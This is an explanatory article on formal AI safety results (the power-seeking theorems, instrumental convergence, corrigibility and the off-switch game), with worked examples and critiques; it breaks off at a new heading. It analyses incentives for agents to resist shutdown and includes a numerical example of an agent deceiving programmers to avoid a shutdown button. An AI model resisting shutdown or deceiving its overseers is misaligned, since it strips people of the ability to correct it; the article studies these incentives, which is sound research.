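# Common misreadings of formal power-seeking and corrigibility theorems

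## The mathematical background: decision processes, rewards and optimal policies

Arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on a few theorems. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in certain simple model environments, and for most goals in a technical sense of "most", the best possible behaviour keeps the agent's options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can gain by leaving a human able to switch it off, because it is unsure what the human wants. Writers also cite these results for broader claims, such as that advanced AI will seek power over people, or that a machine with doubts about its goal will always accept shutdown. Whether the theorems support such claims depends on definitions, most of which come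 from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards.

### Two questions that came before the theorems

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued early on that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include self-protection and acquiring resources. The talk transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) applies the argument to a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it will give a very low score to any action that lets someone turn it off, and it will act to prevent that. It will also gather space, energy and matter, because they help with almost every goal. *The Basic AI Drives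 in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) states the self-protection argument as a conditional: if the goal is good chess, and an agent that is off plays none, the agent should try to stay on.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its standard name and wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguishes "final" goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from "instrumental" ones, which it values as means. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that there are several instrumental values whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He notes that an agent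 may have no reason to expand if it faces rivals of similar strength or cannot easily turn raw material into something useful, and he stresses that convergent reasons do not make an agent's specific actions easy to predict.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's sentence connects with the word "implying". The first is that certain things would help agents reach a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The second claim follows from the first only with a further assumption about the agent, for instance that it has a single goal and does whatever serves that goal best,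 and the theorems include an assumption of this kind.

Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the concept of power plays little explicit role in Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers. Later writers grouped most of the proposed goals under that heading, since survival, resources and information all add to what an agent can do. Turner and colleagues then defined a numerical measure of power, written POWER, which is roughly an average over many goals of how well an optimal agent could do from a given situation.

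The other question is whether anyone can build an agent that accepts correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, started from the arguments just described: an agent that maximises some score has, by default, an incentive to stop its programmers from changing that score, even if it is clever enough to work out that they meant to give it a different one. They call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction in at least these respects:

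1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least to notify the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so any agent that it creates must be corrigible as well.

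Corrigibility requires much more than a working off switch. Soares and colleagues studied part of it through a smaller "shutdown problem". The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. Its utility function (a rule that scores whole outcomes) uses the programmers' ordinary goal if nobody presses the button, and gives a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does.

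If the shutdown payoff is too low, the agent gains by preventing a press of the button, and if it is too high, the agent gains by causing one. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that the ordinary goal is worth 10 to the agent and that, if it behaves normally, there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. With a shutdown payoff of *c*, normal behaviour is worth 5 + 0.5*c* on average. Now suppose the agent can also deceive the programmers, which lowers the goal's value to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. Deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, or 8.1 + 0.1*c*, which is more than normal behaviour whenever *c* is below 7.75. An action that lowers the goal's value to 9 and raises the chance of a press to 90% is better than normal behaviour whenever *c* is above 10.25. In this kind of case, Soares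 and colleagues could remove both incentives by setting the payoff equal to what the agent could get with the button unpressed (10, here). But they also wanted the agent to pass on its obedience to any agents it builds and otherwise to pursue its ordinary goal, and they knew of no utility function that met all their conditions. They called the problem "wide-open", but did not prove that it has no solution.

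### States, actions, rewards and policies

The power-seeking theorems use a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues assume that the sets of states and actions are finite.

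The goal is specified separately from this description, as a reward function that gives a number to each state. Turner and colleagues rely on this separation throughout, because it lets them hold an environment fixed and study what happens as the goal varies.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does over time, and here the discount rate comes in, a number between 0 and 1, written γ, that says how much the next step's reward counts relative to the present one's. The value of a policy from a starting state is the expected sum of its rewards, with each further step shrunk by another factor of γ:

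$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right]$$

Here $R(s_t)$ is the reward of the state that the agent occupies at step $t$. A reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 2 at 0.5. At γ = 1 the sum can grow without limit, so Turner and colleagues compare policies by average reward per step instead. An optimal policy for a given reward function has at least as high a value as every other policy, from every state. At least one optimal policy always exists, and there may be many. For example, if every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal, including one that goes straight to shutdown.

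A robot with three states, Ready, Work and Off, illustrates this. From Ready or Work, the robot can move to any of the three states, including the one it is in. Off is a terminal state, which the robot can never leave, and the theorems usually model shutdown this way. The robot starts in Ready, and the discount rate is 0.9. The table gives the value of three policies under three reward functions, which assign the rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 to the states in different orders.

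| Reward for Ready / Work / Off | Wait in Ready forever | Go to Work and stay | Go to Off | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 / 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | Work |
| 0 / 0.5 / 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | Off |
| 1 / 0 / 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | Wait |

In the top row, a robot that goes to Work collects nothing on the first step and 1 on every step after that, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The environment is the same in all three rows, but swapping the rewards of Work and Off makes it optimal to shut down at the first opportunity, and swapping those of Ready and Work instead makes it optimal never to move. Other policies exist, such as working for a while and then switching off, but none does better than the best entry in its row.

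So "the optimal policy avoids shutdown" is neither true nor false of this environment until somebody specifies the reward function. Turner makes the same point on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, where he says that it is trivial to construct a goal for which dying immediately is optimal, by giving a reward of 1 for death and 0 for anything else. His theorems compare reward functions with the variants produced by swapping which states get which rewards, as in the table, and count how many favour each option.

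The optimal policy can also depend on the discount rate. Suppose the rewards are those in the top row, but the robot needs ten steps to reach Work instead of one, with no reward along the way. At a discount rate of 0.9, Work is worth about 3.5 and shutdown still 4.5, so the optimal policy is to shut down. With the same rewards and a discount rate of 0.99, which gives later rewards more weight, Work is worth about 90 and shutdown 49.5, so the optimal policy is to stay on.

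### The reward function, the optimal policy and the trained agent

Engineers also use reward functions to train systems. They choose a rule that scores behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The reward function, the policy that is optimal for it and the policy that training produces are different kinds of object, though they are easy to conflate. The reward function is an input that the engineers choose. The optimal policy is a mathematical consequence of the reward function and the environment, and it exists before any training starts, whether or not any algorithm could find it. The trained agent is an actual system whose behaviour depends on its design, its data and how long it was trained.

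Two of the cases that Thorstad collects illustrate the difference between a badly chosen reward function and a failure to learn the optimal policy. In one, the designers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. This behaviour scored well, but the reward function did not match what the designers wanted. In the other, an agent was rewarded for opening chests and learned to open them with keys, but along the way it developed a goal of collecting keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The reward was sensible, but the agent did not follow the optimal policy for it, which is to open chests.

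The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues assume that an agent behaves optimally for its reward function, which stands for whatever goal the agent might have. The theorems do not model learning. Turner and colleagues chose optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents", hoped that future work would extend the results to learned policies, and noted that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. This is a legitimate starting point, but it means that a sentence such as "the agent seeks power because its reward function makes power optimal" skips the step from what would score best to what the system actually does.

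### What a theorem gives, and what counts as misreading it

A theorem guarantees its conclusion only if the environment, the agent and the goals meet its conditions. If one condition fails, the theorem doesn't show whether the conclusion is true or false. According to Tarsney, the power-seeking theorems generally assume that the agent maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards, and they also make substantial assumptions about the situations it faces. In Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares's 2016 model, for example, an agent allocates resources among separate regions that evolve by fixed rules. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, so in Tarsney's view results like these can give it only limited support.

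Misreading a theorem means attributing to it a claim that its statement does not entail. One example is "Turner and colleagues proved that a sufficiently advanced AI will resist shutdown". They ruled out this reading themselves, writing that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". On AXRP, Turner added that the paper on its own should not significantly change anybody's estimate of real-world AI risk, since it deals with optimal policies and with agents that see the whole state of their environment. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. This may well be right, but citing it as a proven result would also be a misreading.

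The claim attributed to the theorem may still be true. Some future AI may resist shutdown for the reason Omohundro gave for his chess robot, or for a reason nobody has modelled, and experiments on actual systems could show this without a theorem. A gap in one argument for a claim is not evidence against it, so it is also a mistake to conclude that there is nothing to worry about because the theorem does not prove the claim.

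The results and the criticism of them span about a decade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, released *Corrigibility* in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), and it appeared at a workshop in Austin in January 2015. The off-switch game followed in November 2016. Turner and colleagues released the first version of their power-seeking paper in 2019 and the published version in 2021. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results in 2022, as did Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in 2023. Later work on the off-switch game includes *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), in which human and machine each see only part of the situation, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the human first sends the machine a message about their preferences. The philosophical critiques began in 2024 with papers by J. Dmitri Gallow and by Thorstad.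 In June 2025, Tarsney partly defended the idea that power is useful for most goals. The current version of Thorstad's critique is from June 2026.

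## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with a small environment of eight states. The agent begins in Start, and its first move takes it to a room on the left, a room on the right, or Off, a terminal state that stands for shutdown. It can never return to Start. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two other states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either R1 or R2 forever, or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in L1, but whenever it visits L2 it must return to L1 on the next step. The environment is deterministic.

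The right room gives the agent slightly more options than the left room, and Off gives it no choice. Turner and colleagues measure this difference with POWER, then prove theorems about which moves have more POWER and which are optimal. The move with more POWER is sometimes not the optimal one.

### POWER and its values

The definition starts from a view with a following among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The simplest measure of this ability is the value of the optimal policy from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. It has two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of the state that it is already in, over which it has no control, and it usually grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 1. POWER corrects both:

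$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of an optimal policy from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the current state's reward. The factor in front turns the discounted sum of later rewards into a weighted average, so if all rewards are between 0 and 1, POWER is also between 0 and 1.

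Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in Off collects Off's reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so Off has a POWER of 1/2. An agent in R1 can spend all its later steps in whichever of R1 and R2 pays more. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so R1 has a POWER of 2/3. L1 falls in between. On the next step, and on every second step after that, the agent can take the better of L1 and L2, which is worth 2/3 on average. On the steps in between it has to be in L1, which is worth 1/2. With discounting, this gives

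$$\text{POWER}(\text{L1},\gamma) = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{2}\gamma\right)$$

At a discount rate of 0.9 this is about 0.59. As the discount rate falls to 0, L1's POWER approaches 2/3, because having to return to L1 hardly matters to a very impatient agent. As the rate rises to 1, L1's POWER falls to 7/12, or about 0.58. Turner and colleagues also give an upper limit on POWER, which is the average of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. With eight states and uniform rewards, the limit is 8/9. A state reaches it if the agent can step from that state directly to any state and stay there.

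POWER-seeking is defined only by comparing actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has, on average, at least as much POWER. An agent that prefers a room with two places to stay over a room with one is POWER-seeking in this sense. The formula for POWER includes no other agents, so whether POWER has anything to do with power over people is a separate question.

The ranking of states also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the agent is certain to have a reward function that gives a reward of 1 in Off and 0 elsewhere, then Off has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, and R1 has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues wanted a sense in which Off has less POWER than R1 without having to pick a convenient distribution, and they found one by looking at what happens when states swap rewards.

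### Swapping rewards between states

Suppose a reward function assigns 1 to L1 and L2 and 0 everywhere else. Going left is optimal. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms, entrance for entrance, L1 for R1 and L2 for R2, gives a reward function that assigns 1 to R1 and R2, and going right becomes optimal.

The same swap works for every reward function that favours the left room. Call the original reward function $R$ and the swapped one $R'$, and compare the most that the agent can collect by going each way. Under $R'$, an agent that goes right can copy the best left-hand route step by step and collect the same rewards, so going right under $R'$ is worth at least as much as going left was under $R$. Every left-hand route is also a copy of some right-hand route, so going left under $R'$ is worth no more than going right was under $R$. Together,

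$$V_{R'}(\text{right}) \;\ge\; V_R(\text{left}) \;>\; V_R(\text{right}) \;\ge\; V_{R'}(\text{left})$$

So the swap turns each reward function that makes going left better into one that makes going right better, and it never turns two into the same one, because repeating the swap restores the original. But it doesn't always turn a reward function that makes going right better into one that makes going left better, because the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2. Suppose the reward is 1 in R2, 0.9 in L2 and 0 elsewhere, with a discount rate of 0.9. Going right is worth 8.1 and going left about 3.8. After the swap, going right is worth about 7.3 and going left about 4.3, so going right is still better.

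Turner and colleagues generalise this from one swap to all possible swaps. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions that result from reassigning its rewards among the states. Thorstad's example assigns 3 to Off, 2 to L1 and L2, 1 to R1 and R2, and 0 to Start and the two entrances, which makes shutting down optimal. Its orbit has 1,680 members. One assigns 3 to R2 and 1 to Off, which makes going right optimal, and another assigns 3 to L1 and 2 to Off, which makes going left optimal.

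The power-seeking theorems define "most" by counting. One option is better than another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second. Each member counts once, and members that favour neither do not count. The definition also covers distributions over reward functions, which have orbits of their own. A single known reward function is the special case of a distribution that gives it probability 1.

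This "most" is weaker than the everyday word because a tie is enough, so an option that wins in exactly half of the members of each orbit still counts as better for most. It is also stronger, because the inequality has to hold in every orbit, and a single orbit with the opposite majority refutes the claim. Some distributions stay the same after any swap, for example when every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Their orbit has one member, so for them the inequality holds outright. Turner and colleagues note that some members of an orbit may be likelier than others in practice. Counting them equally is therefore a choice, and it may not be a sensible one for real goals.

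### Results that hold at every discount rate

Turner and colleagues compare states by the options they offer. For each policy, they record how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. The set of all these records from a given starting state represents what the agent can do from there. One set "contains a copy" of another if swapping pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first.

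Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. If the first state's set of records contains a copy of the second's, then for most distributions the first state has at least as much POWER. The copy only has to include the records that are uniquely best for some reward function at some discount rate. The result holds at every discount rate from 0 to 1, and it ranks R1 above L1 and L1 above Off. However, it does not prove that most distributions put all three states in that order, because the members of an orbit for which Off has less POWER than L1 need not be the ones for which L1 has less than R1.

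Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, which lead from the same state. Its main condition is that the records after the first action contain a copy of the records after the second, and it has two conclusions, each with a further condition:

- The first action tends to seek more POWER, provided that the agent can't get back to its present state after taking the second.
- The first action is also optimal for most reward functions, provided that the agent can reach the states that lie behind the two actions only by taking one of those two actions now.

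Both conclusions hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1, and both apply to the choice between right and left.

Thorstad applies the same result to shutdown, and concludes that at any discount rate most reward functions favour going left over going to Off. This does not follow, because the condition about copies fails. An agent that chooses Off is in Off from the next step on. No left-hand route keeps the agent in one state from the next step on, because it first has to pass through the entrance, where it can't stay. Two small orbits show that the conclusion is also false. In one, a single state has reward 1 and all the others have reward 0. In the other, a single state has reward 0 and all the others have reward 1. The table gives the optimal first moves at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

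| The state that differs | It pays 1, the others 0 | It pays 0, the others 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all three | all three |
| Off | Off | left, right |
| Left entrance | left | right, Off |
| L1 | left | right, Off |
| L2 | left | all three |
| Right entrance | right | left, Off |
| R1 | right | all three |
| R2 | right | all three |

In the middle column, three members favour left over right and three favour right over left, a tie that the definition allows. In the last column, right beats left by two to one, as proposition 6.9 requires. But Off also beats left by two to one, because a zero in either the left entrance or L1 spoils the left room, while only a zero in Off spoils Off. This orbit alone refutes the claim that most reward functions favour left over Off at these discount rates. The theorems about shutdown need a different measure of success, the average reward per step.

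### Results about average reward

An agent that maximises average reward is indifferent to anything that happens only for a limited time, so the entrances no longer matter. Only the share of time it spends in each state in the long run matters. From Start there are six long-run patterns: staying in Off, L1, R1 or R2, alternating between L1 and L2, and alternating between R1 and R2. The last is never strictly best, because the agent would do at least as well by staying in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward.

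Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach from the same state. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be strictly best for some reward function, then for most reward functions, ending up in the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the smaller one. For example, the set that consists of staying in R1 and staying in R2 contains a copy of the set that consists only of staying in Off. Proposition 6.12 is the counterpart for POWER. At a discount rate of 1, a state tends to have more POWER if the agent can reach more long-run patterns from it, again in the sense of containing a copy.

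Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to an agent that can reach, with certainty, at least two states in which it can stay forever. For any given one of these states, ending up somewhere else is, for most reward functions, at least as likely to be average-optimal as staying there. If there are three or more such states, the reverse claim is false.

The corollary applies equally to every place an agent could stay, whether that is Off, R1, or one particular spot in the middle of a room. Shutdown is special only because it is a terminal state, which the agent can't leave. A robot can pass through the middle of a room on its way elsewhere, so the corollary doesn't imply that it avoids that spot. But to end up anywhere other than shutdown, it has to avoid shutdown altogether. That is why "agents tend not to end up in any given place" implies "agents tend to avoid being shut down".

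Thorstad's reward function, whose orbit has 1,680 members, illustrates the count. Staying in Off gives a higher average reward than any alternative in 321 of them, ties for the highest in 149, and is worse than some alternative in the other 1,210, including every case in which Off has zero reward.

The theorems do not give a probability of avoiding shutdown, but for this environment a short calculation does, if every state's reward is again uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. Let Off pay $x$. Shutdown is average-optimal if R1 and R2 both pay at most $x$, which has probability $x^2$, and if the left room offers no better average. Staying in L1 must pay at most $x$, and so must alternating between L1 and L2. The probability of that is $\tfrac{3}{2}x^2$ when $x$ is at most 1/2 and $2x-\tfrac12-\tfrac12x^2$ when it is larger. Averaging over $x$ gives

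$$\int_0^{1/2} \tfrac32 x^4\,dx + \int_{1/2}^{1} x^2\left(2x-\tfrac12-\tfrac12x^2\right)dx = \frac{113}{480} \approx 23.5\%$$

Shutdown is optimal for 23.5% of reward functions drawn in this way, going right for 47.1%, and going left for 29.4%. R1 and R2 account for 23.5% each, the same as Off, because the three are interchangeable under average reward. The calculation doesn't penalize shutdown itself. The other options combined are optimal more often because there are several of them. If there were 99 other places to stay and no cycles, shutdown would be optimal for 1% of reward functions.

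The step from 50% to 99%, which matters for arguing that shutdown avoidance is nearly certain, relies on the assumption about independent rewards. The theorem guarantees only that at least half of each orbit weakly favours the larger set. Turner and colleagues expect the tendency to be stronger in more complex environments, where there are usually many ways for keeping options open to be optimal and few ways for closing them off to be optimal. They leave open whether a million different suitable swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one.

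"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" leaves a gap for discount rates just below 1. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. The paper does not prove the corresponding statement about which actions are optimal, and suggests it as future work. Corollary 6.14 is therefore a result about agents that maximise average reward. An agent with a discount rate of 0.99 may well behave the same way, but the corollary doesn't show it.

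### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal agents do not always tend to seek POWER, even though POWER is by definition the average of what an optimal agent can achieve. In proposition B.1, Turner and colleagues compare two actions at a discount rate of 1, again with uniform rewards. The first leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the second to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3 and the second with a probability of 2/3.

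Turner's post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019) describes someone who can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. After trade school, they can still go to college. Trade school has more POWER because it keeps all three careers open, and the best of three random rewards is 3/4 on average. College leaves two careers open, and the best of two rewards averages 2/3. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, the best one is a college career two times out of three, and in those cases there is no reason to go to trade school first.

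TurnTrout wrote the post as a correction after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with his interpretation of an earlier theorem. He concluded that an example "kills any hope" of a general theorem that agents seek out the states with the most power, because some of those states are too far out of the way. The optimal choice depends on where the agent starts and what it would have to give up to reach the more powerful state.

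POWER and the probability of being optimal differ partly because POWER reflects how much the agent gets from its best option, averaged over reward functions, whereas the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an option is best. For example, keeping a third career open raises the average, but for most reward functions it is still not the optimal first move.

Another example is a car on a one-way street with five positions, the last of which is a terminal state. In each of the first four positions, the car can wait or move on. With uniformly distributed rewards and a discount rate that approaches 1, the first position has a POWER of 5/6, and each move forward lowers it, to 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Waiting in the first position is therefore the POWER-seeking action. But waiting there is optimal only if that position has the highest reward, which happens one time in five. Otherwise,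 the car should drive on. In keeping with corollary 6.14, only one reward function in five makes it optimal to end up in the terminal state. Theorem 6.13 and its corollary are about where an agent ends up, and they often imply nothing about its next move.

Drawing a conclusion about the next move requires what Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road, where two actions lead to non-overlapping sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set then tends both to be average-optimal and to seek POWER. The first move from Start is such a fork. The street isn't, because everything the car can reach after moving on was also within reach while it waited.

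### Which environments qualify

The theorems hold for any finite MDP that meets their conditions, so their scope depends on how many interesting environments meet them. They assume that the agent behaves optimally and that its reward depends only on the state. They also have three main requirements beyond these assumptions about the agent.

The first is an exact symmetry. Some swap of states has to turn the smaller set of options into part of the larger one, so it is not enough for one action to leave "more options" than another in the ordinary sense. Suppose one action leads to a loop of three states, which the agent has to keep going round, and another leads to a hundred states in which it can stay. No swap turns a loop into a place to stay, so theorem 6.13 does not apply. Its conclusion still holds here, because an argument like the one for the two rooms works with a little more work.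 But some options can't be compared at all. Tarsney similarly argues about power in general that, in many situations, no notion of power that would be useful for most goals ranks the agent's options, so the thesis that agents converge on power doesn't help to predict what they will do.

The second requirement is separation, and reversible actions often violate it. If a robot can cross a room and then cross back, it can end up in some of the same places whether or not it crosses, so theorem 6.13 can't rank the two moves. Turner and colleagues prove that reversible moves hardly affect POWER when the agent is patient. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most one minus the discount rate, or 0.01 at a discount rate of 0.99. They write that forks with separate options "seem reasonably common in environments with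 irreversible actions". Shutdown is the clearest case, since none of the options the agent has while on remain once it is off.

The theorems formally cover random environments, but the third requirement rules out most kinds of randomness because the copies must also match in their probabilities. For example, one action might lead to shutdown with 75% probability and otherwise to a single safe state, while another leads without risk to a hundred states where the agent can stay. For the theorem to apply, some route after the second action would have to split the agent's long-run time 75 to 25 between two states, and no such route exists.

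In online discussions of the paper, one critic argued that this excludes most random environments, including variants of one of the paper's own examples. Turner and colleagues apply corollary 6.14 to Pac-Man, in which a ghost that catches the player ends the game, and conclude that most reward functions make it average-optimal not to die immediately. The corollary requires states that the agent can reach with certainty and stay in. In Pac-Man these are end states, which include the ghosts' final positions. If even one ghost always moved at random, the player could not be certain of reaching any particular end state, and the corollary would not apply. According to the critic, it applies to the real game because the ghosts move at random only while they are unable to kill. The critic also complained that readers need about twenty definitions to work out when the theorems apply, and that informal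 summaries such as "more options" make the theorems look more general than they are.

Turner accepted part of this. He agreed that the conditions needed a clearer explanation, and his reply gave essentially the same advice about forks. On randomness, he argued that an environment that almost has the right symmetry should almost obey the theorems, because under uniform rewards a small change in the probabilities of events should only slightly change how often each action is optimal. This is plausible, but he offered it only as a sketch. The published paper mentions irregular randomness as a difficulty and leaves "almost similar" sets of options to future work. Turner also said that, partial observability and similar complications aside, he could use the theorems to reason about nearly every environment he thought of. That is some evidence that the theorems are useful, but it is a weaker claim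 than saying that these environments meet the formal conditions.

Another objection concerns how finely the model divides the world into states. If the state includes a complete log of the agent's actions, which keeps growing whatever happens, then every action leads to a new branch of possible futures. All the branches have the same shape, even the one in which the agent has been destroyed, so with independent rewards for all these states, every action has the same POWER. Turner agreed that most reward functions in such a model favour no particular action. But he replied that the log would have to keep recording the choices of an agent that no longer exists, which no real security camera could do, and that the goals people would want to give an agent are not random preferences over log entries.

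Thorstad constructs the opposite case by replacing Off with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave but can move around in freely. He suggests that each state could stand for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of those in either room, and the theorems imply that entering it tends to be optimal. With ten such states, uniformly distributed rewards and an average-reward criterion, entering Dreamland is optimal about 76% of the time, compared with 23.5% for the single Off state. Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, and value them alike, then counting states was not a good guide to what agents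 would do.

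## What the off-switch game proves

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models a robot that doesn't know its reward function, unlike the agents in the power-seeking theorems. The robot's task is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure how good its planned action would be for her.

Uncertainty about the goal doesn't change an agent's behavior on its own. In an MDP, an agent that is unsure of its reward function and can't learn more about it behaves exactly as if the reward function were the average of the candidates, weighted by probability. An off switch changes this because the human's use of it can be evidence about the reward. If a well-informed human turns the agent off, the planned action was probably bad.

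### The game

The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can wait, which means telling the human what it plans to do and letting her decide whether it proceeds or goes off.

The human has a choice only if the robot waits. The table gives the payoffs, where $U$ is the value of the action to her, which may be positive or negative, and being off counts as 0.

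| Robot's move | Human would press the switch | Human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | $U$ |

Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's objective is the human's utility, $U$. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot may be unsure because people can't write down everything they want. It may also lack some fact about the world that the human knows, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an off switch would be useful even on a robot that knew her preferences exactly.

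Deference in this game means choosing to wait. It is binding, since a robot that has asked the human then does whatever she decides.

### The theorem for a human who never errs

The main theorem assumes a "rational" human, who lets the robot proceed if $U$ is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. This is stronger than everyday rationality, because she also has to know what the action is worth. Under this assumption, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

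The proof takes a few lines. With this human, waiting pays $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so it always pays the larger of $U$ and 0. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, this is at least as much as acting would pay ($U$) and at least as much as switching off would pay (0). The same must then be true on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the best the robot can do without asking. Waiting beats acting at once by the average loss the human prevents, $\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$, and beats switching off by the average gain she lets through, $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Both margins are positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, which proves the second part of the theorem.

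In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells Russell's example of a robot assistant that considers booking an expensive hotel for its owner. The robot believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, she agrees with a probability of 60%, and the booking is worth 30 on average in those cases, so asking is worth 18. If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, the robot is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so the robot should still ask, but it gains only 0.5 by doing so.

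The two ranges are equally wide, so in that sense the robot is equally uncertain in both cases, but the advantage of asking falls from 8 to 0.5. The advantage depends on how much loss the robot expects the human to prevent, so more uncertainty means more deference only if other things are held fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the robot's belief is normally distributed, the incentive to wait grows with the variance if the mean stays the same, and shrinks as the mean moves away from 0.

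"The Off-Switch Game" compares its theorem to a standard result on the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Under certain assumptions, an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Here the evidence is the human's decision, which shows whether $U$ is positive or negative, the only thing the robot needs to know to choose well.

The human's decision gives the robot useful evidence only if that decision depends on $U$. If she presses the switch at random, the expected utility of waiting is a weighted average of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. This can't exceed the larger of the two, so the robot never strictly prefers to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues studied in 2015 as essentially this case, and they connect it with the earlier finding that an agent could at best be indifferent about its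 shutdown button.

The incentive also disappears if the robot is certain of $U$. If it knows that the action is good, waiting is no better than acting at once. If it knows that the action is bad, waiting is no better than switching itself off. In both cases, waiting is worse if there is any chance that the human decides wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also concludes, for several models of a human with limited rationality, that the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

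### A human who sometimes errs

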